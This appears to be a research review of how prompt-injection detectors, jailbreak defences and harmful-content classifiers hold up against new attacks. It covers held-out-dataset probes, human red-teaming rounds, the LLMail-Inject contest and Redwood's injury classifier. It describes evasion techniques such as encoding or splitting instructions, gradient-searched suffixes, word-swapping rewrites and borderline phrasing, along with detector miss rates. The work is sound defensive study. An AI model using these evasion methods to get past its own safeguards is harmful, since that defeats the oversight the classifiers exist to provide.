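| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Gap in points |
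|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (all malicious) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. The Enron row shows that a gap between datasets is not always about attacks. Enron consists of ordinary business emails, and its gap comes entirely from a rise in false positives. With Enron left out, most of the emails remaining in the training data probably carried an attack, so the probe may have learned to associate emails with attacks.

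Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. For these, recognising the dataset is enough to determine the label. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Single-label datasets explain only part of the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of labels.

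To look for the shortcuts themselves, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Let wⱼ be the weight that the probe gives to feature j when it trains on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ the weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = min over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, meaning that it loses more than half its weight when one particular dataset is absent. Shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Google's Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, and for the Llama model the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Removing all the Llama shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same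 information, so Fomin does not claim that these particular features cause the gap.

Seven attempts to close the gap also failed. Four changed how much weight the probe gave to different datasets, attack categories or labels during training, which either lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by up to a point or made no difference. Penalising the probe during training for information that identifies the dataset added 0.4 points, but the results were unstable. Deleting the shortcut features for Gemma added 0.7 points. Fomin also removed from the activations the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on one collection of email attacks by 21.4 points, but lowered it by 34.4 on a collection of attacks on AI agents and reduced the average by 1.75. Removing 16 random directions did almost nothing. Information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with information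 that identifies an attack, so a blue team cannot simply delete the dataset information.

Fomin then left out whole categories, such as all the jailbreak datasets at once. This leave-one-category-out test combines an unfamiliar dataset with an unfamiliar category, and average accuracy fell by only a further 2.6 points. Accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% on harmful requests but barely changed on jailbreaks (70.8% to 69.8%) or on injections hidden in other material (62.3% to 61.6%). For these probes, most of the difficulty came from the unfamiliar dataset, and an unfamiliar category usually added little. Results also varied widely within categories. With one dataset left out at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

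### Carrying a threshold to new attacks

Fomin's accuracy figures use a threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Nobody knows the best threshold for an attack that has not happened yet. Biswas, in the June 2026 study, therefore fixed each detector's threshold on one dataset of short prompts, at a false positive rate of 1%, and kept it for all the others. The detectors were ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The table gives the share of attacks that each one missed:

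| Attacks | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, from the dataset that set the threshold | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scams and misinformation inserted into documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in documents that change the form of the output | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

All three detectors did much better on jailbreaks than on the dataset used to set their thresholds. Biswas attributes this to their training, since developers built the detectors to catch similar attacks. An attack that is new to the tester can therefore still resemble the classifier's training data.

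Biswas also measured how sure the detectors were when they missed an attack. The measure is the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. It stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. However, a missed attack by definition scores below the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so the measure could hardly have been lower than 0.97. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, well below the thresholds. A company that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would still not send these.

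Adjusting the threshold afterwards did not fix ProtectAI v2's performance on attacks inside documents. Its AUC there was 0.42 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing, and with false positives on those documents held to 1%, it missed at least 98% of the attacks. A general-purpose language model that Biswas asked to judge the same texts missed 80.5% of the instructions that change the form of the output. But its AUC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower threshold would probably catch many more. The two detectors had similar miss rates at the fixed thresholds, and only the AUC showed that the language model needed a new threshold while ProtectAI v2 needed new training.

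Some apparent failures on a new dataset are disagreements about labels. BIPIA includes instructions to do something harmless but unrelated to the user's task. Liu counts these as attacks, and no detector except PIGuard caught more than 39% of them. Biswas left out instructions such as recommending a book, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to give them a low score.

### When training on one family was enough

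*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) seems to point the other way. It describes a defence for chatbots rather than text classifiers. The defence strengthens or weakens the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, so that the chatbot refuses harmful requests. The researchers trained it on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts and tested it on nine kinds of attack against five chatbots.

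The defended chatbots rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when their harmful training prompts came from three families: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters to add to a request. When the prompts came from a single family, the average was 96.4% with plain requests, 98.3% with human-written jailbreaks and 97.2% with GCG. The refusal rate for harmless prompts that sound dangerous stayed between 10% and 12%. In the study on leaked developer instructions, a classifier similarly caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from held-out families, with no false positives.

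Several differences between the tests could explain why these results are so much better than Akhi's or Fomin's. The chatbots already rejected 71.2% of the attacks on average before Obidov and colleagues added their defence. The chatbots' developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, so the defence only had to strengthen that tendency rather than learn what is harmful from 15 examples. Consistent with this explanation, training on plain requests, which contain no trick, worked almost as well as training on all three families.

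Most of the unseen attacks were also less new than they sound, because five of the six that the three-family version had not trained on resemble GCG in using the model's gradient to search for text that will make an attack succeed. The sixth, PAIR, has another language model rewrite the request. On DeepSeek, one of the five chatbots, the version trained only on GCG rejected at least 97% of the prompts from each gradient-based attack, but 89.8% of human-written jailbreaks and 83.4% of PAIR's prompts. This was the widest difference among the five chatbots, but it shows that averaging over nine attacks can hide a weakness against a different family.

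Obidov and colleagues drew the harmful prompts for all nine attacks from the same four public benchmarks, and the ordinary harmless prompts from a fifth. In the study on leaked instructions, the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, and all four attack families had the same goal. Both tests held out the attack family but kept the same datasets, which left in place most of the cues that Fomin removed by holding out datasets. The second study's false positive rate of zero could reflect a good classifier, or one that had learned to recognise that pool of harmless prompts.

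A held-out attack is easier to catch if it leaves intact the features the classifier has learned to detect. For example, a string added to the end of a harmful request leaves the request readable. Akhi's two main held-out attack types differ in how much of the instruction they leave visible. Splitting an instruction into two pieces preserves most of its words, and the classifier caught 88.1% of those attacks without having trained on any. It caught 18.2% of the attacks that hid the words by encoding them.

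## What did repeated rounds with human attackers achieve?

In 2019 and 2020, three groups of researchers ran the loop with people as the red team and published results for every round. Dinan and colleagues worked on offensive messages. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the same approach to textual entailment, and *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) applied it to hate speech. The classifiers were versions of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version from 2019. None had more than about 360 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current models, so their scores don't show how well current models would perform.

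| | Dinan and colleagues | Nie and colleagues | Vidgen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | 20 trained annotators |
| Classifier | BERT-base | BERT-large, then RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Rounds | 3, plus one with conversations | 3 | 4 |
| Texts | 1,000 attacks per round, plus 3,000 with conversations | 162,865 for training, including failed attacks | 41,255, including failed attacks |
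| Red team's success by round | 4.56, 2.56 and 1.6 points out of 5 | 18.3%, 8.1% and 8.6% | 54.7%, 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% |

The attackers worked under different rules in each study. From round 2 on, Dinan's workers had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. Nie's workers received a paragraph and a target label, and wrote a sentence that followed from the paragraph, contradicted it or did neither, depending on the label. They had five tries to fool the classifier in round 1 and ten in later rounds, and other workers then checked the sentences that succeeded. Vidgen's annotators wrote both hateful and harmless entries. From round 2 on, half of their entries were small edits that reversed the true label of an existing entry (contrast sets), for instance by redirecting an insult from a social group to the local council.

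### What people write when they try to fool a classifier

Dinan and colleagues also had a control group write 3,000 offensive messages without a classifier to fool. They compared 100 of these messages with 100 attacks from round 1. Profanity appeared in 13% of the control messages and none of the attacks. Negation was more common in the attacks (23% versus 12%), as were figurative language (19% versus 11%) and messages that require knowledge of the world (14% versus 8%). Most of this shift came before any retraining, because the original classifier already caught most swearing. A search using a list of swear words found them in 18.2% of the control messages, 2.6% of round 1 attacks and 1.2% of round 3 attacks. The word "not" appeared in 5.8% of round 1 attacks and 9.8% of round 3 attacks.

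Vidgen's annotators also had more success with subtle attacks. Over rounds 2 to 4, implicit abuse fooled the classifier 46.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for threats. Implicit abuse rose from 15% of hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4. In the entailment study, more than 30% of the successful attacks that the researchers examined from each of the first two rounds involved working with numbers, such as calculating someone's age from two dates. That share was much lower in round 3.

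Some of Vidgen's annotators also took shortcuts, writing the same sentence again and again and changing only the group it insulted. The classifier learned these templates easily, so the researchers banned them after round 2. Their classifier scored well when every annotator contributed to both the training and the test data, but much worse when they held out some annotators' work. They therefore took about half of each test set from people who had written nothing in the training data. Nie and colleagues also reserved some workers for testing. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the part those workers wrote, a difference the researchers call negligible.

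### Did the classifiers become harder to fool?

The red team's success rate fell in all three studies. In Dinan's study, workers kept getting past the original classifier, so retraining explains most of the fall. The other two studies are harder to interpret because things other than the training data also changed between rounds.

Nie and colleagues replaced BERT with a group of stronger RoBERTa classifiers after round 1, so the fall in the attackers' success rate from 18.3% to 8.1% reflects both retraining and a better model. In round 3 they kept RoBERTa but added paragraphs from news, fiction and other sources to those from Wikipedia. The overall success rate rose slightly, to 8.6%, but on Wikipedia paragraphs it fell to 6.9%. The best estimate is therefore that one more round lowered the success rate by about one percentage point. These figures count only successes where other workers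 confirmed the label. In round 2, 16.6% of sentences seemed to fool the classifier, but only about half of those passed this check.

In the hate-speech study, annotators wrote the contrast sets without seeing the classifier's response, so success rates from round 2 on are not strictly comparable with the rate in round 1. The annotators also gained experience. Vidgen and colleagues suggest that their growing skill hid some of the classifier's improvement, which could be why the rate hardly changed between rounds 3 and 4.

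A more informative check is to test each classifier on rounds that came after its training. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries, for four versions of Vidgen's classifier:

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| The same, plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
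| The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| The same, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on round 1 doubled the score on round 1 but did not improve the scores on rounds 3 and 4. Adding round 2 raised both of those scores by about 14 points, although the classifier had not seen any entries from the later rounds. Adding round 3 then made little difference. A classifier trained on round 2 alone scored 74.9 on round 4, so round 1 and all the public datasets together contributed almost nothing to performance on round 4.

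Round 2 was the first to include contrast sets, and the first in which the researchers gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to try. Either could explain why training on round 2 helped on later rounds. However, half of the entries in rounds 3 and 4 were also contrast sets, so part of the gain may come from training on that format. The researchers also repeated the round 2 entries a hundred times in the training mix. Without repetition, adding round 2 raised the round 4 score by 8 points.

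The entailment results look more like Vidgen's first round. BERT scored 28.8% on round 3 attacks when trained only on older datasets, 29.3% after training on round 1 as well, and 33.4% after rounds 1 and 2. Random guessing would score 33%. Training on round 3 raised the score to 46.1%. The scores are low partly because the test contained only sentences that had fooled RoBERTa. But the same selection applies to every version of BERT, and the two earlier rounds together helped only about a third as much as the round 3 data.

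Sometimes more training data is not enough because the classifier lacks the information it needs. After Dinan's workers began to succeed again by attacking within a conversation, the researchers trained new classifiers on those attacks. A classifier that read only the reply reached an F1 score of 59.0, while one that also read the preceding conversation reached 66.4.

### Tests that the red team did not write

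A classifier in use mostly sees ordinary text, so a loop that improves results on attacks could still make it worse overall. The control group in the offensive-language study allows a direct comparison, since one classifier trained on the ordinary messages and another on the same number of attacks. These are their F1 scores for offensive messages after three rounds:

| Test texts | Original classifier | Retrained on ordinary messages | Retrained on attacks |
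|---|---|---|---|
| Comments from Wikipedia discussion pages | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| The control group's messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from all three rounds | 0 (every attack had to fool it) | 41.8 | 67.6 |

Training on attacks made the classifier much better against attacks and somewhat worse on everything else. On the Wikipedia comments, which came from the original training source, its score fell by only about five points, but it produced roughly two and a half times as many false alarms as the original classifier. That estimate is based on recall and precision. Recall, the share of offensive comments that the classifier caught, rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, while precision, the share of flagged comments that really were offensive, fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. The classifier retrained on ordinary messages produced only about 1.3 times as many false alarms as the original. A website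 with mostly harmless comments might well prefer the original classifier.

Nie and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy. After RoBERTa trained on all three rounds, its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI, two older entailment datasets, stayed within half a point of its earlier level. Accuracy on both datasets also held up when the researchers replaced some of the SNLI and MNLI training examples with attacks, keeping the total the same, so the result was not simply due to adding the attacks to a large amount of ordinary data.

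Other researchers had built stress tests, each aimed at one weakness. On these tests, accuracy rose most on numerical reasoning, from 62.1% to 80.6%. The red team had relied heavily on this kind of reasoning in the first two rounds. Accuracy on antonyms rose by four to five points, and accuracy on negation, misspellings, sentence length and misleading word overlap changed by less than one point.

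Vidgen and colleagues tested their classifiers on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short texts that test 29 specific abilities, such as telling hate speech from a quotation that condemns it. Accuracy rose from 60% for the original classifier to 95% for the one trained on three rounds of attacks. After one round, the classifier recognised 91% of the hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the original had. After three rounds, it recognised over 90% of both.

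HateCheck is a separate dataset but not a fully independent test. It tests much the same weaknesses as the list that annotators received in round 2, so the classifier's training had already covered many of them. In addition, 21 entries matched HateCheck texts when the researchers ignored capital letters and punctuation. The researchers also caution that a high score rules out particular weaknesses but doesn't prove general ability.

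### Do the gains reach beyond adversarial data?

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Their systems answered questions by selecting words from a short passage, so they were not strictly classifiers. The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA (another small model of the period), or ordinary questions with no model to fool. All three groups worked from the same pool of passages. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

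After this single round, models trained on adversarial questions were usually better at answering other adversarial questions than models trained on ordinary ones. On one earlier collection of attacks, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% of the time after training on ordinary questions. On 12 outside datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. For BERT, it did significantly better on nine of the 12, and by more than ten points on six. One dataset where adversarial questions often helped was DROP, which was also collected adversarially.

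The workers' choice of questions suggests a reason. In the BERT experiment's test set, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that had fooled the model. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted a bonus asked about something else. A model trained only on questions that had fooled BERT therefore had few examples involving dates.

Kaushik and colleagues could test part of this explanation because they had kept the questions that failed to fool the model. They trained on a random sample of all the questions the adversarial group had written, including the failed ones. On SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, RoBERTa scored 60.0% when trained only on successful attacks, 65.4% when trained on the random sample and 66.4% when trained on ordinary questions, so discarding the failed attacks accounted for most of the gap. Training on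 adversarial questions also matched training on ordinary ones on more datasets when the researchers added the model's original training data.

Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round was too few. In their 20-round entailment study, one group of workers faced a RoBERTa classifier that was updated, a second faced one that stayed fixed, and a third faced none. Eight researchers wrote a test set of 1,000 examples that were meant to be difficult but not to fool any particular model. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on the first group's data scored 84.4% on this test. It made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the third group's data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. Human accuracy was 93.2%.

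However, ordinary data gave the best results over the first four rounds before levelling off. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have reached much the same conclusion as Kaushik and colleagues. They suggest that a small set of varied and difficult examples is hard to learn from, while a large one covers more of the task. The sentences written against the updated classifier were longer (12.1 words on average, compared with 10.1) and used more distinct word pairs. Their labels were also harder to predict without the paragraph they referred to, with a model guessing correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sentences.

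The number of rounds cannot be the whole explanation, because training on attacks against the unchanging classifier also beat training on ordinary data by the end. The studies also differed in how many attacks they collected per passage. Wallace and colleagues collected nearly 700 usable attacks on each of only ten paragraphs, and tested on questions about the same ten. Kaushik and colleagues had 11,330 training questions that had fooled BERT, about three for each of 3,412 passages, and tested on other people's datasets.

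The advantage disappeared when Wallace and colleagues tested the classifiers on part of MNLI and on HANS, a dataset that targets classifiers that rely on word overlap. Both were unfamiliar material, and classifiers trained with any of the three methods scored about the same on them as the classifier they had started from. The two studies are therefore compatible. Many rounds of attacks on the same material improved the classifier's performance on that material, even when the test questions were not attacks, but neither study found a general benefit on unrelated datasets.

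The two studies still differ on whether adversarial data does harm there. Kaushik and colleagues usually found a loss, and Wallace and colleagues found no change. One likely reason is that Wallace's 20-round study trained on failed attacks as well as successful ones and started from a classifier already trained on large ordinary datasets. Kaushik's losses shrank under both of those conditions. The difference in task may also matter.

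Attacks written for one classifier can also be less useful to another. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a newer model, on the same sentences, it scored 85.8% with attacks on the updated classifier and 83.1% with ordinary data. The attacks therefore reduced its errors by 16%, compared with 26% for RoBERTa. Each attack cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary sentence, but the researchers still consider the attacks better value because adding more ordinary data had stopped helping.

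### More variety from the same amount of work

If a red team's attacks help mainly against similar attacks, it makes sense to vary how the team works. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) used a different method in each of four rounds to collect German hate speech data, with gelectra-large, a 335-million-parameter model, as the classifier. In round 1, annotators invented attacks freely. In round 2, they checked machine translations of entries from Vidgen's English collection. In round 3, they reviewed newspaper sentences that the classifier had wrongly flagged, and in round 4 they made small edits that reversed the label of difficult examples. The four rounds produced 10,996 examples.

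Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points, both on test examples from the same collection and on the German version of HateCheck. Performance dropped slightly on posts and comments from the web. The HateCheck result needs the same caution as before, because many of the round 2 examples came from the English collection whose annotators had received the list of weaknesses.

The researchers then trained on just 800 examples at a time:

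| Added training examples | Change in HateCheck accuracy (from 76.8%) |
|---|---|
| 800 from round 1 (free invention) | +2.8 points |
| 800 from round 2 (translations) | +1.2 points |
| 800 from round 3 (newspaper sentences) | −2.1 points |
| 800 from round 4 (edits that reverse the label) | +1.3 points |
| 800 drawn from all four rounds | +9.8 points |
| All 7,701 training examples | +12.2 points |

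Training on a mixture of 800 examples achieved most of what the full set did, and far more than training on 800 from any single round. The balance of labels partly explains this. Nearly three quarters of the round 2 examples were hateful, while almost all the newspaper sentences were harmless. The original classifier correctly labelled only 35.7% of HateCheck's neutral sentences about protected groups as harmless. Training on 800 examples from round 2 lowered that to 4.3%, so the classifier treated almost any mention of such a group as hate speech. Training on the mixture raised it to over 90%.

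Another way to save work is to have a program imitate the human attacks. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, trained a text generator on the first round of Nie's entailment attacks and used its output as extra training data for BERT-large. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 43.4% on round 2 and from 29.4% to 39.9% on round 3. In Nie's own experiments, BERT trained on real attacks from both earlier rounds reached 33.4% on round 3, though the training procedures differed. Adding attacks from TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program, lowered accuracy on round 2 to 27.9% and barely changed it on round 3.

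In a sample that the researchers checked, only 39% of the labels from a simpler version of the generator were correct, compared with 51% for TextFooler. Surprisingly, this version helped almost as much as the better one, whose labels were 78% correct, and the researchers could not explain why. On hate speech the gain was much smaller, with the AUC for the last round rising from 0.77 to 0.79. The researchers tested only on attacks that people had already written against other classifiers, and nobody tried to fool the improved ones. The experiment therefore measured resistance to existing human attacks that the classifier had not seen.

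### Larger models and larger crowds

By 2024, a general-purpose language model could match a hardened small classifier without going through the training loop. On the German test set, Goldzycher and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 62.3 for their original classifier and 82.2 after four rounds. GPT-4 scored 80.9 with instructions alone and 83.3 with five examples in its prompt.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that tested both kinds of detector against a much larger red team. The target was an AI agent, a simulated email assistant, but several of its defences were detectors that looked for prompt injections in incoming mail. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts, with 208,095 distinct texts. They knew in general terms which defences they faced, got feedback on every attempt, and were not penalised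 for failing.

The text classifiers caught 60% to 68% of attacks. A general-purpose language model instructed to look for injections caught 99.4%, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it. Many successful emails looked like normal business messages, which helps explain why classifiers that judge the text alone struggled. About one attack in 170 still got past the language model, and contestants could try as often as they liked.

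The contest also showed that a good score on familiar attacks may not carry over to new ones. Fewer than 5% of attacks from earlier public collections had succeeded against SecAlign, a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest against it, 32% succeeded.

Between the phases, the organisers strengthened the defences, as a blue team would. They installed a newer version of one classifier, rewrote the language model's instructions, and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. The blocklist forced contestants to find new wording, so the attacks changed at the same time as the defences. The contest provides a large and varied collection of human attacks, but it therefore cannot isolate the effect of retraining as Wallace's three groups did.

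## Why did the 2022 injury classifier look more robust than it was?

The human red teams of 2019 and 2020 faced classifiers that were still fairly easy to fool. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, to build one that practically never let a harmful text through. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and the classifier discarded the new sentence if it described a character being injured. The researchers chose injuries to stand in for a catastrophic mistake by a future AI system, partly because people without special expertise can recognise an injury.

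The definition of injury was broad. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, as did a sentence revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed.

The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 304 million parameters. The researchers first trained it on 166,210 passages, about 10% of which contained an injury, and then collected attacks in three stages:

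| Stage | Method | Passages for training | Labelled as injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors wrote passages and watched the classifier's score | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrase | GPT-3 reworded the manual attacks, and the researchers kept versions that the classifier accepted | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewriting | Contractors edited violent passages with help from a program | 4,904 | 62% |

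The program in the last stage highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the program listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. Contractors could submit a passage once its score was below 0.05, and other people then labelled it. This labelling mattered most for the paraphrases, because most of those that the classifier accepted were harmless.

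After each stage, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far, removing enough ordinary passages to keep the total at 166,210. They set the thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so a classifier rejected any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. At that setting it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That rate is workable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but not for a spam filter. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49% to 50% of the time, so the strict threshold barely reduced quality.

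### The favourable results

The main measure was the average time that contractors needed to find a new failure. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Attack | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The main experiment, which used the tool, lasted 14 days. Every day the researchers randomly assigned each contractor one of the four classifiers, without telling them which one. Fatigue or growing skill is therefore unlikely to explain the doubling.

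Later classifiers also resisted most attacks that contractors had aimed at earlier ones. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start and that retraining had created few new ones.

On 100,033 new passages that nobody had written to fool a classifier, each of the four classifiers missed 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injuries. Retraining had done no visible harm. But the original classifier had missed only 2, which left almost no room for improvement, and the counts are too small to show which classifier was best.

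The later classifiers' failures also appeared milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each attack had fooled, and the attacks on later classifiers scored somewhat lower. The most severe of the ten against the original classifier mentioned the loss of a hand, while the most severe against the final one only implied that a character's father had died.

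### The correction

By August 2022, Ziegler was calling the results "a little bit disappointing" in a podcast interview, Filan's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). A month later he published a correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022), which said the original announcement had been too positive in tone. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of failures on random text or eliminated blatant failures. In about 40 minutes, a team member using the rewriting tool had produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he "died instantly", followed by a jumble of words about patrol vehicles and spying. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%.

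At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier flags a text only if it assigns a probability above 50% to an injury. According to the correction, the classifier at this threshold accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation data, although labellers had found injuries in about two thirds of them. Ziegler concluded that the model was too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 human-written attacks.

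Yet the original paper reports very few misses on the same kind of validation data. Both results can be true because the thresholds differ by a factor of more than 200. A rewrite that scores 0.01 is caught by the strict threshold, even though that score means an estimated 99% chance that it is harmless. Most of the violent rewrites must have scored between 0.002 and 0.5, so training had raised their scores only enough to pass the strict threshold.

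That alone does not make the classifier bad. If harmless rewrites had scored 0.0005, a threshold of 0.002 would have separated the two groups perfectly. But the low miss rate is much less impressive if harmless rewrites also scored 0.01.

### What a doubling of the time is worth

The time it takes to find a failure is a useful measure when a classifier rarely fails on random text. After the original classifier filtered the generator's output, about 3 in 100,000 sentences still contained an injury. The researchers would have had to label about 33,000 sentences to find one, while a contractor using the tool could find one in 13 minutes.

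The researchers calculated the average by dividing the total time spent on a classifier by the number of successful attacks. If failures turn up at a steady rate, and m is the average time, then

P(at least one failure within time t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

Doubling the average time an attacker needs to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26, slows attacks but would not stop someone who needs only one failure. The chance of finding one within an hour falls only from 99% to 90%, while the number found in an eight-hour day falls from about 37 to 18.

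An average also does not show how the successes are distributed, and researchers cannot calculate one if some searches never succeed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents, addresses both problems with methods from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last. It plots the share of harmful goals for which the red team has succeeded after one strategy, two strategies and so on, and includes failed searches in the total. The area under the curve is larger when successes come earlier, so it can distinguish two systems that attackers eventually beat equally often.

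Later measurements on chatbots show much larger gains than Redwood's. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in December 2025 that experts needed 40 times as long to get past one model's biological-misuse safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models, but also gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A time to failure therefore describes one kind of harm and one group of attackers, and may not hold for others.

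### Borderline attacks and repeated tactics

Redwood's contractors were told to lower the classifier's score as much as possible while keeping the injury. An easy way to do that is to make the injury borderline. In one typical attack, a character who has just cut someone's throat remarks that her companion made it look easy the day before, which implies an earlier killing without describing it. Pairs of labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the attacks in the test data, compared with 0.4% of the random passages. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, labellers could not answer "Unsure" on the test data, and many doubtful passages were counted as injuries.

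The training data therefore contained few blatant injuries of the kind that later got through, and the 26 minutes is mostly the time needed to find a doubtful case. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler said he would rather have trained the classifier on a wide definition of injury and tested it on a narrower one, leaving a safety margin between the two.

The severity ratings are also less reassuring than they looked, because nobody had asked the contractors for severe injuries and the ratings partly reflect what the contractors were looking for. A researcher who used the same tool with different tactics found an unambiguous death. Finding out how bad the remaining failures can be requires rewarding the red team for severity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers safeguards for chatbots, does this by counting an attack as successful only if the chatbot's answer earns at least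 half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards.

The researchers also retrained the classifier too rarely, updating it only once while contractors were collecting tool-assisted attacks for training. Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, recalls that euphemisms and other simple tricks failed at first. Its workers then found a few approaches that succeeded, such as implying an injury or describing it poetically, and built on those. Since the classifier rarely changed, they had little reason to look for others. Ziegler thinks that retraining after each of many small batches of attacks might have quickly blocked the favourite tactics and forced the contractors to find new ones. Wallace and colleagues had worked this way, over 20 rounds.

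### Recognising the attack instead of the injury

Ziegler suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier "recognizing telltale signs" of the attacks. Replacing words one at a time produces odd prose. During a successful attack shown in the paper's appendix, "I don't fraking believe it" became "I Can't hardly process it". In the training data, 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites contained an injury, compared with about 10% of the ordinary passages. The classifier could therefore reduce its training error by giving a higher score to any passage that sounded like a rewrite, whether or not anyone got hurt.

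The classifier had not learned to recognise the style of the rewrites with confidence, because it scored almost all of them below 0.5. A classifier that could identify rewrites with certainty, but had no other information about them, should have given each one a score of at least 0.62. But with a threshold of 0.002, even weak evidence that a passage was a rewrite was enough for the classifier to flag it.

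The good results on older attacks cannot settle the matter, because a classifier that recognised the style would also have resisted them. A decisive test would vary the style and the injury separately. The figures below are invented to show what each kind of classifier might flag:

| Passage | Flagged by a classifier that recognises injuries | Flagged by a classifier that recognises the style |
|---|---|---|
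| Injury, edited with the tool | 95% | 95% |
| No injury, edited with the tool | 25% | 95% |
| Injury, disguised by other people without the tool | 95% | 30% |
| No injury, ordinary text | 25% | 25% |

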